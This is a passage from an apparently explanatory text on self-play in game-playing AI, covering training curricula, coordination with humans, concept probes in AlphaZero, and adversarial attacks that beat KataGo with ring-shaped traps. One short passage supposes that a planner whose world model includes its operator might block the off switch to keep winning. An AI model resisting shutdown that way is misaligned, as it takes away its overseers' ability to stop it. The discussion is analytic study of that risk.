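The minimax theorem guarantees that a good strategy exists but gives no practical way to find it in a large game. Self-play helps by supplying suitable opponents. A beginner who only plays champions loses nearly every game, so good and bad moves get the same score of −1. Against a copy of itself, the beginner wins about half the time, so small improvements show up in the results. The copy improves at the same rate. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, attributes the speed of self-play to this automatic curriculum.

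An equal opponent isn't always enough for a program to learn. In the online game *Generals.io*, two players move armies around a mostly hidden grid, and each tries to capture the other's base, the "general". Two programs that move at random are equally strong, but they hardly ever find each other's general, so their games provide almost nothing to learn from. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, therefore had to design part of the curriculum by hand. They started the two generals only 2 to 6 squares apart and increased the distance in stages to at least 17, moving the program up a stage when it won 60% of its games against a random player.

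### Strategies that go in circles

Self-play can also cycle through strategies without producing a stronger player. If a rock-paper-scissors program always switches to the move that beats its latest version, it goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the previous one in every game, but none is better than the first.

One remedy is to train against all earlier versions. If the program always picks the best reply to its whole history, the shares of rock, paper and scissors in that history approach the equilibrium of a third each, even though the latest version keeps switching between them.

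*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people enjoy have a similar structure. In its picture, a game's strategies are stacked by strength, and the width at each level represents how many of them beat each other in cycles. The stack is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again at the top, where there are few different styles of play.

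The middle can be enormously wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Their proof uses players that begin by placing stones on their own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Once both have identified themselves, the one that is supposed to lose resigns. Nobody plays like this, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that a learning program would get caught in one.

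Experiments by Czarnecki and colleagues come closer to actual training. For each of several real games, they collected about 1,000 sample strategies and simulated learning with a population of them. At each step, they replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies in every game, but above a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost all of the games. Picking the weakest replacement is pessimistic, but they consider it a fair imitation of gradual learning.

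AlphaZero may have been able to train against only its latest version because search makes even a mediocre network play sensibly. That would keep the program out of the range of skill where strategies most often beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. This explanation is hard to check because nobody can measure how extensive those cycles are in full-size Go.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, introduced in 2019 for the video game StarCraft II, used a much more elaborate arrangement. Players build an economy and an army while most of the map is hidden. An early attack may beat a player who invests in the economy but lose to one who invests in defence, and the defensive player falls behind the one who invests in the economy. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league. Its *main agents* played one another and earlier versions. *Main exploiters* trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and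 *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the whole league. An exploiter didn't have to be a good all-round player, since its purpose was to expose weaknesses for the main agents to fix.

AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players, which is very strong but not superhuman. It is poor evidence for what self-play alone can do, because it began by imitating replays of human games and its later training penalised it for moving too far from human play.

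*Generals.io* provides better evidence that self-play can be enough. Straka and colleagues trained a program without human games or a league. It played only against its current self, for a reward of +1 or −1 at the end of each game, with a bonus during training for keeping its policy varied. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. They also found that a running average of the network's weights played better than the latest weights. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, the average of the strategies tried during self-play can be better than the latest one, although averaging weights isn't the same as averaging strategies. StarCraft II is much more complicated, so a league may still be useful there.

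### Bluffing without psychology

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. If a player only advanced with strong pieces, the opponent would learn to retreat from them, and the player could then use weak pieces to chase away the opponent's strong ones. A good player has to bluff sometimes, but not too often. The minimax theorem also covers games with hidden information, so the right frequency of bluffing is part of the equilibrium and doesn't depend on the opponent's psychology.

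Finding the equilibrium is harder than in chess because the value of a move depends on what the opponent believes about the hidden pieces, which depends on how the player would have moved with other pieces. Self-play here tends to cycle or become chaotic. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) controlled this in their program Ataraxos with a penalty that keeps its policy close to random play. Early in training, the penalty is strong and the policy changes in large steps. The penalty and the step size then shrink together.

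Ataraxos also searches before each move. A separate network, trained on the program's own games, guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces are. For each guess, the program tries its candidate moves and plays on for up to 40 turns, using its own policy for both sides. It then shifts its policy towards the moves that did best on average.

The search treats every opponent as a copy of Ataraxos. In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more titles than any other player. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time to look for weaknesses between games, and received extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the world championship.

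Training cost a few thousand dollars and took 163 million games. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program, cost about 500 times as much in computing and needed 30 times as many games. DeepNash also learned by self-play but did not search, and it ranked third on the Gravon games site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

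### Which side of the road?

Suppose two cars meet on a road without markings, and each driver can keep left or right. Both score 1 if they make the same choice and 0 if they crash. Self-play solves this quickly, because whichever choice is more common at the start earns more reward and takes over. But one training run may settle on left and another on right, and the two resulting programs will then crash whenever they meet, even though each drives perfectly with a copy of itself.

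In a two-player zero-sum game, any maximin strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any maximin strategy for the other, so players trained separately to exact equilibrium strategies don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play. They do need to agree in a driving game where two drivers each choose a side of the road. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, but the drivers crash if one has learned to keep left and the other to keep right. Worst-case reasoning is little help, since the best guarantee comes from choosing a side at random, which causes a crash half the time.

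Carroll and colleagues add a cooperative version of their earlier example. The program models its human partner as choosing well, so it picks a branch worth 8 points to both of them. The partner makes a mistake, and they get 1 point, the worst result available.

### Secret codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which the players work together to build five coloured stacks, for up to 25 points. They can see each other's cards but not their own, so they rely on hints, which may only name a colour or a number. Regular partners give these hints extra meanings.

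Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 programs with the same self-play method but different random starts and network designs. The programs averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, a program used a hint about a particular colour as a signal to discard the first card, but its partner treated the hint as a signal to play the second card.

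Their remedy, *other-play*, is easiest to see in a game with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine. Two strangers who do this match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11, but they would get 0.9 if they both chose the tenth. Other-play finds this solution by shuffling the labels of equivalent levers (or, in Hanabi, the colours) between the partners during training, so that a private agreement about a particular label is useless.

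Hu and colleagues tried this with and without an extra training task, in which the program predicts whether each of its cards is safe to play:

| Training method | Score with a copy | Score with the other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with copies are almost identical, so they give no warning of how badly a program may do with strangers.

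Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Other-play used no human games, though somebody had to specify that the colours were interchangeable. The scores were still well below 24, perhaps partly because the club members weren't experts.

Ataraxos also set records in Hanabi for two to five players, but it played with copies of itself, so the records don't show how well it would play with people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) still treats cooperation with people in Hanabi as an open problem that self-play doesn't solve. Its organisers built simulated human partners from more than 100,000 human games so that researchers can test new methods without recruiting players.

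Human data can make a large difference when a program plays with unfamiliar people. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi programs trained with human games scored higher with unfamiliar human partners than experts did. The experts had each played Hanabi for over 500 hours, but many of them usually play with people they know, and the two-player version used in the test isn't particularly popular among advanced players.

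### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup. They recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They trained a second program to cook alongside this network, and compared it with programs trained by self-play or in a population of other programs.

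Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one of the three types of program. The program trained with the human imitation earned significantly more reward overall than either of the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

The self-trained programs had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if all traffic would go in one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of two pots and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. Human players often learned to work around these habits, which probably made the difference between the programs smaller than in simulations.

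Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that an erratic partner prepares a program for more situations whether or not the partner resembles a person. They thought this unlikely because training in a population of programs had not helped. But they suggested that training one program on many kitchens might make self-play work better.

Later studies give the alternative explanation more support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a program trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, which a computer had generated without human games. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it scored higher than the average for people with an expert human partner, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha and colleagues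 trained a program across many kitchens, using a generator that can produce billions of them, so that it couldn't rely on a habit that only works in one. Their self-trained program worked with real people better than competing methods did.

Human data is not always necessary for cooperation. Training with a variety of partners can replace it when the main problem is that an agent adapts poorly to new partners. In a cooking game, for example, any good player, human or artificial, has to avoid blocking the other.

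### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy combines competition and cooperation. Seven players each command a European power, write their orders in secret, and reveal them at the same time. An attack usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without human data. DORA became superhuman in a two-player, zero-sum variant. In the full game, its play was incompatible with that of programs first trained on human games. The researchers took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman play among people.

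A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined self-play with imitation. They first trained a network to predict human moves. Their planner then looks for a policy π that does well while staying close to this human policy τ, much as AlphaZero's search balances its action values against the network's priors. For fixed action values Q, π(a) is proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), where a larger λ keeps π closer to τ. Suppose people choose move A, worth 0, 90% of the time and move B, worth 1, 10% of the time. With λ = 1, the planner chooses B about 23% of the time. With λ = 0.2, it chooses B about 94% of the time. A large λ helps predict people, who play somewhat sensibly but keep their habits, while a small λ helps the planner choose strong moves against them.

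Two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third in the Elo ratings.

### Knowledge of people

A program needs human data when success depends on a human convention that the task doesn't determine and that the program can't pick up in time. Self-play can teach a program to keep to one side of the road, but it can't teach it that people in Britain drive on the left. The program has to get that information from people, such as through records of their behaviour, a written rule, or enough time watching them.

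Such a program needs information about people, but it doesn't need to share their motives. Diplodocus used a model of human play to choose moves that would improve its own score. The same applies to information about a person's preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* player who wants to make only tomato soup. The program had trained with a varied set of self-trained partners, but it still added onions, which made the soup worthless. To be a better partner, it would have to recognise the player's preference for tomatoes, but it wouldn't have to share it.

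## How superhuman play differs from human understanding

A program trained only to win at chess or Go isn't rewarded for judging positions the way people do. It could win without any of the ideas that players use to understand the game, and it could be superhuman in average strength but still lose to an opponent who searched for its weaknesses. Researchers have looked for human ideas inside AlphaZero's network, and for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned in much the same way.

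### Chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts while it trained. They define a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple rule gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others use formulas from an older version of Stockfish to measure mobility or king safety.

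The researchers calculated these numbers for positions from 100,000 human games and ran the same positions through the network. They then trained linear probes, like those in the Sokoban studies, on every layer at many points in training. For a concept with a range of values, they scored each probe by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average of the true values. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

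Early in training, probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. By step 64,000 of a million, a probe on the tenth of the network's 20 layers had an r² above 0.75, meaning its squared error was less than a quarter of that from always guessing the average. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead, as Leela's network also seems to. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, many of them related to pawns, never became predictable.

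An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses a concept. McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe may have found something that merely tends to accompany the concept, and this probably happened with their probe for Stockfish's score. In all 12 positions where it overestimated White's chances most, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, so its network has to take them into account. The probe had apparently found AlphaZero's own evaluation, which is similar to Stockfish's but not the same.

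The natural next test is to change the activations and see whether the moves change. McGrath and colleagues considered this but pointed out that it could push the network into states that never occur in play, where its output would mean little.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, are more pessimistic about the overlap with human ideas. They studied the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on a chess engine's evaluations. Probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre, were about 80–85% accurate in the early layers but usually only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. The researchers conclude that the later layers, which decide the move, use increasingly alien representations.

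But McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar decline in AlphaZero for a few concepts, including threats, and they offer more ordinary explanations. Later layers may have used the information and discarded it, just as a person who has decided on a move no longer needs to keep every threat in mind. Or those layers may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The probes' accuracy fell by 1.5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe. The network played much worse, with its rating falling from 2,750 to nearer amateur level. The drop in playing strength is stronger evidence than the probe results that the network depends on familiar patterns, since the rules and strategic ideas are nearly the same in both games.

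### The order in which ideas appear

AlphaZero's network learned the value of the pieces first. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its evaluations from a few human concepts, and found that material (the pieces each side has left) began to matter around training step 16,000. Mobility, king safety and threats followed from about step 32,000. By step 128,000, the weights for the pieces were close to the values beginners memorise, in which a rook is worth about five pawns.

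Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions from sample games before he saw these results. He thought the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it judged material better, and lost to the one from step 64,000 largely because it misjudged attacks on the king.

People learn chess in roughly this order too, but their openings became more varied over the centuries, while AlphaZero's became less varied during training. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves by their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each move. White has 20 possible first moves, so an untrained network that gives them equal probability has an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. After training, three versions of AlphaZero had between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, about as much variety as an even choice among seven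 or eight moves. Recorded human games from before 1800 have only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits, equivalent to an even choice among three or four moves.

Chance also affected which moves the system learned to play. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, two of four training runs settled on the Berlin defence as a reply, with probabilities of about 90%. The other two gave the more traditional pawn move almost as high a probability. People long considered the Berlin defence slightly inferior, until Kramnik helped to make it fashionable.

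AlphaGo Zero's progress in Go also resembled a human learner's at first. Silver and colleagues describe its play after three hours of training as greedy for captures, like a beginner's. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It found *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that professionals hadn't known.

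AlphaGo Zero learned about *ladders* surprisingly late. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening capture at every move. The group escapes only if it reaches a friendly stone on the way. People learn this in their first lessons, because they can follow the diagonal with their eyes and check what lies on it. Each convolutional layer in AlphaGo Zero's network passes information only one point further across the board, and a search would have to follow the chase for dozens of moves. This probably explains the delay, though Silver and colleagues didn't test it. KataGo's developer avoided the problem by giving the network an extra input that marks which stones a ladder can capture.

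### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

If AlphaZero has ideas that no person has thought of, people might be able to learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas from the network and teach them to grandmasters.

They represent a concept as a list of weights, v, one for each activation in a layer. To find one, they compared activations from lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred (z⁺) with activations from lines that it rejected (z⁻). They then looked for a v, with as few non-zero weights as possible, such that

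v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

for the pairs they were comparing. Nobody has to name the concept in advance.

Many weight lists could satisfy this condition and still be uninteresting, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, which they tested by training another AI system on example positions and checking whether it improved on new ones. The concept also had to be novel, meaning it contained information that human games lack.

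The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles whose solutions were AlphaZero's moves. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some of the puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

The study tested only four champions, and if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. All of them studied the solutions, so there was no untaught group to show how much they would have gained from practice alone. AlphaZero's moves counted as the right answers, so a higher score means closer agreement with AlphaZero, not necessarily more wins. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. Still, the champions seem to have learned at least some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's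 extra strength from examples, so that strength is unlikely to come entirely from ideas that people can't grasp.

### Predicting people instead of beating them

AlphaZero's training rewards winning, so any resemblance to human play is a by-product. The developers of the chess program Maia wanted it to play like a human. They trained a network like AlphaZero's to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess, and left out the tree search, according to *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025). The first version, from 2020, had a separate network for each range of ratings, so that it could imitate weak players as well as strong ones.

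The usual measure is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions from real games in which the program's first choice is the move the person played. Maia-2, which covers all skill levels with one network, reached 53.25%. *Otter* (2026) reports 55.23% for a program that also uses the earlier moves and time, but only 47.61% for a version given only the position. Otter's developers took Maia-2's figure from its own paper and didn't rerun the program, so the two-point difference between the programs is not very informative.

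The newest version, Maia-3, appeared in *Chessformer* (2026). Its developers trained it on fast games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that every skill level counted equally. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on a program that builds on Maia-3, calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves to date.

An accuracy of 55% is better than it sounds. A chess player has over 30 moves to choose from on average, and no program could get close to 100% because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, even the same amateur won't always play the same move in the same position.

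*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) notes that chess engines built to win match human moves less often than Maia does. They still often agree with people, because in many positions a good player and a perfect one would make the same move. The moves on which they differ include human mistakes, which Maia has to reproduce and an engine has to avoid. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's self-trained networks predicted about half of professional moves, only a few percentage points less than the network trained on human games. These match rates don't show whether a program and a person choose a move for the same reasons.

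### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. An early version of KataGo had already beaten ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

Wang and colleagues trained an *adversary*, a program meant only to beat one particular opponent. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. In ordinary self-play, a search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network. The adversary used KataGo's network instead, so it could look for moves that KataGo would answer badly. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

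The first adversary tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early and ending the game while the adversary was ahead under the Tromp–Taylor scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games this way, but most people would have said KataGo had won on the board. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

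A second adversary, trained against this corrected version, found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to detect that the ring is in danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

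The adversary also beat KataGo without the passing correction, even when KataGo searched for a very long time:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by about ten points. Still, more search clearly made KataGo harder to beat, but did not make it safe.

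The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, and no set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle. An exact equilibrium strategy would at least break even against any opponent, so KataGo's worst-case play was still far from equilibrium after self-play training.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without computer assistance, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

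### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. It began winning again with a slightly different ring, taking 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations.

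Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after KataGo had practised for longer, along with two others. In the second, the program and an adversary took turns to improve for nine rounds, and about 18% of the program's training games were against the latest adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the fault lay in layers that look only at small areas of the board. New adversaries beat all three:

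| Defence | Simulations per move by the defended program | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries in the table used rings. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside, but a person would find them about equally easy to deal with.

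The defences had some effect. After nine rounds, the program could beat every adversary it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues also attacked it with an adversary it had not trained against, which won 81% of games when the program used 512 simulations but only 4% when it used 4,096.

The December 2023 version of KataGo also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Another adversary got it to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations. KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, but it failed to use that information properly.

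The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional layers are the cause, though they may contribute. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exposes its mistakes. They suggest training against a much greater variety of attacks, but finding them takes a lot of computing. In their nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender.

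### Shallow skill or narrow experience

These defeats may mean that KataGo's skill was shallow all along. Every beginner learns that a group with no empty points next to it is captured, and a player who understands this rule can apply it to a group of any shape, including a ring. KataGo's network seems instead to have learned a way to recognise safe groups that works for ordinary shapes. KataGo's search does use the rule, but it relies on the network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions.

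The alternative is that KataGo is strong only in the kinds of position that arise in self-play. Large surrounded rings are presumably rare when two strong copies play each other, so the network had few chances to lose because of one and learn from the loss. This would explain why so little practice was enough to stop the original adversary. It also fits the fact that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before them, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

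Lack of experience can't be the whole explanation, because the defended programs trained against many rings and still failed against slightly different ones. If experience were all they lacked, they should have learned to deal with rings in general.

The evidence is consistent with KataGo having deep skill in the positions its training covers and generalising poorly outside them. "Shallow" is a poor description of its skill as a whole, because a player with a superficial grasp of Go would lose to professionals in ordinary games, and KataGo beats them. People judge ordinary positions less well than KataGo does, but they know a few rules that hold everywhere, which gives them some protection in unfamiliar positions.

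### Human blind spots

People have blind spots too. *Modeling the Centaur* describes research on "invisible moves" in chess, good moves that players tend to overlook. For example, players tend to prefer advancing to retreating, and to follow rules of thumb from chess clubs even when the rules don't apply. Maia learned from human games and, as expected, seems to have acquired most of the biases that the paper examined, but it was no more reluctant than Leela to move backwards.

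The comparison with KataGo is also unfair to the program in one respect. The ring adversary's training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own, and none of the versions of KataGo it faced learned from the games. The adversary could also run KataGo's network on any position. Nobody can copy a grandmaster, stop the copy from learning, and play against it until something works. If someone could, they might well find tricks that beat world champions, so the fact that no such tricks are known is weak evidence that people don't have comparable weaknesses.

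Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a simple explanation. KataGo had to train on many examples, and the next variation of the attack still beat it.

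## Reward, goal and motive told apart

While an adversary closes in on its ring of stones, KataGo still plays the moves it rates most likely to win. The ratings are badly wrong, but the program hasn't started aiming at something else. Describing the program this way assumes that winning is its goal, but its developer gave it a reward, which is different from a goal.

AlphaZero's reward is the number that its training procedure records at the end of a game. This reward exists from the start of training, when AlphaZero plays random moves and doesn't yet steer towards any outcome. In a match after training, the result no longer changes the network, but AlphaZero still steers towards a win from almost any position. A program can therefore have a reward before it has a goal, and keep the goal after the reward has stopped. A motive is a psychological state, and neither the reward nor the steering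 shows that AlphaZero has one.

### Half a point or twenty

People who watched AlphaGo's matches noticed that it gave up points when it was ahead. Suppose it is leading near the end of a game and has two moves to choose from. One wins by half a point 99% of the time, and the other wins by twenty points 95% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first move has an expected reward of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the second 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so AlphaGo chooses the first.

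Suppose one move has a 99% chance of winning by half a point, another has a 95% chance of winning by twenty points, and a loss after either move is by twenty points. If the reward were the margin, the first move would be worth 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.295 points and the second 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 18. A program trained on that reward would choose the second move.

AlphaGo also gambles when it is behind. A move that certainly loses by half a point is worth −1, while one that wins one time in ten and otherwise loses by fifty points is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The same calculation leads it to play safe when it is ahead, though a spectator might call the gamble desperate and the safe play cautious. Human players also simplify the game when they are ahead, but often because they are nervous about losing a won position.

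For most of a game, points and winning chances rise together, so a program that aims to win looks like one that aims for a large margin. Only positions where the two goals conflict can show which one the program has.

### The king and the off switch

When a line in AlphaZero's search ends in checkmate against it, the moves that lead there get low values and few visits, which is enough to explain why it guards its king. Fear also makes a person avoid danger, but it can spoil their concentration, outlast the danger and affect unrelated decisions. AlphaZero's avoidance of checkmate consists of low values on certain moves, and nothing in its design carries them over to unrelated decisions.

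AlphaZero also does nothing to stop its operators from switching it off. Its model of the world is the rules of chess, which cover only positions and legal moves. No position represents a power cut and no legal move prevents one, so the search can't compare a future in which the program keeps running with one in which it stops.

This indifference comes from the limits of the planner's model rather than from its goal. An interrupted game does not count as a win. If a planner had the same goal but its model included the operator and the switch, and its actions could affect them, it might calculate that blocking the switch raised its chance of winning, even if it had no fear of death.

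### Whether AlphaZero has a goal at all

Dennett argued that we are entitled to talk about a thing's goals when this helps us predict what it will do. He called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. Someone playing against a chess computer can't work out its moves from its circuits, but can expect it to take an undefended queen because a player who wanted to win would do so. Dennett's argument is a reply to the objection that AlphaZero only multiplies numbers and that the goal of winning is something spectators attribute to it.

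*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but "wanting to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description ("heat when it's too cold") and the goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, a goal-based description is far simpler. The paper applies this to AlphaGo's policy network, even without its search. A mechanical description would be a huge list of weights, while the goal takes one short sentence.

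They then turn the comparison into a probability. A *device* is a direct rule for converting inputs into actions. An *agent* is a system that mostly takes the best actions for some reward function. Starting from even odds,

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the candidate agents, and D is the same average over the candidate devices. In their test world, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. There are four candidate goals, one for each balloon. A device responds only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 combinations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. If the triangle finds its way around several walls to the red balloon, one of the four goals predicts this well, but only a small share of the rules would produce it.

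Orseau and colleagues' method would presumably classify AlphaZero as an agent, but nobody can do the calculation exactly because it starts by working out the best actions for each goal, which for chess would mean solving the game. They tested the method only in small gridworlds, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out. The result also depends on which agents and devices the observer includes as candidates. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further. It treats the stance as optional, holds that many different interpretations usually fit the same system, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be separated even in principle. On this view, "AlphaZero wants to win" is a good description but not the only correct one.

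Past behaviour alone also can't show whether a result was a goal or an accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

Their main example is a mouse that stands on ice between two squares. It chooses left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the cheese moves mostly to the left, or the ice starts to reverse three quarters of the mouse's steps, left becomes the better choice. The mouse is an agent if it learns of the change and switches, but not if it always chooses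 right, even if that used to work well.

A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. The thermostat and the process that created it pass when taken together, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but they generally don't count the finished policy as one because its weights no longer change.

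AlphaZero falls in between. Suppose we change chess so that the player who delivers checkmate loses. AlphaZero's network alone would still play for checkmate, but its search uses the rules of the game, which a programmer can edit. After the edit, AlphaZero would avoid giving checkmate wherever its search reached the end of the game, though the network would still steer it towards checkmate from further away. MuZero couldn't adapt even this much without more training, because its search contains no rules to edit. The Sokoban network that plans internally presumably couldn't either, since its weights encode how pushes work.

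MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give goal-directedness an amount. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain outcome than by guessing at random. So that clumsy agents count too, they allow for any level of skill. For a single choice, the assumed policy is

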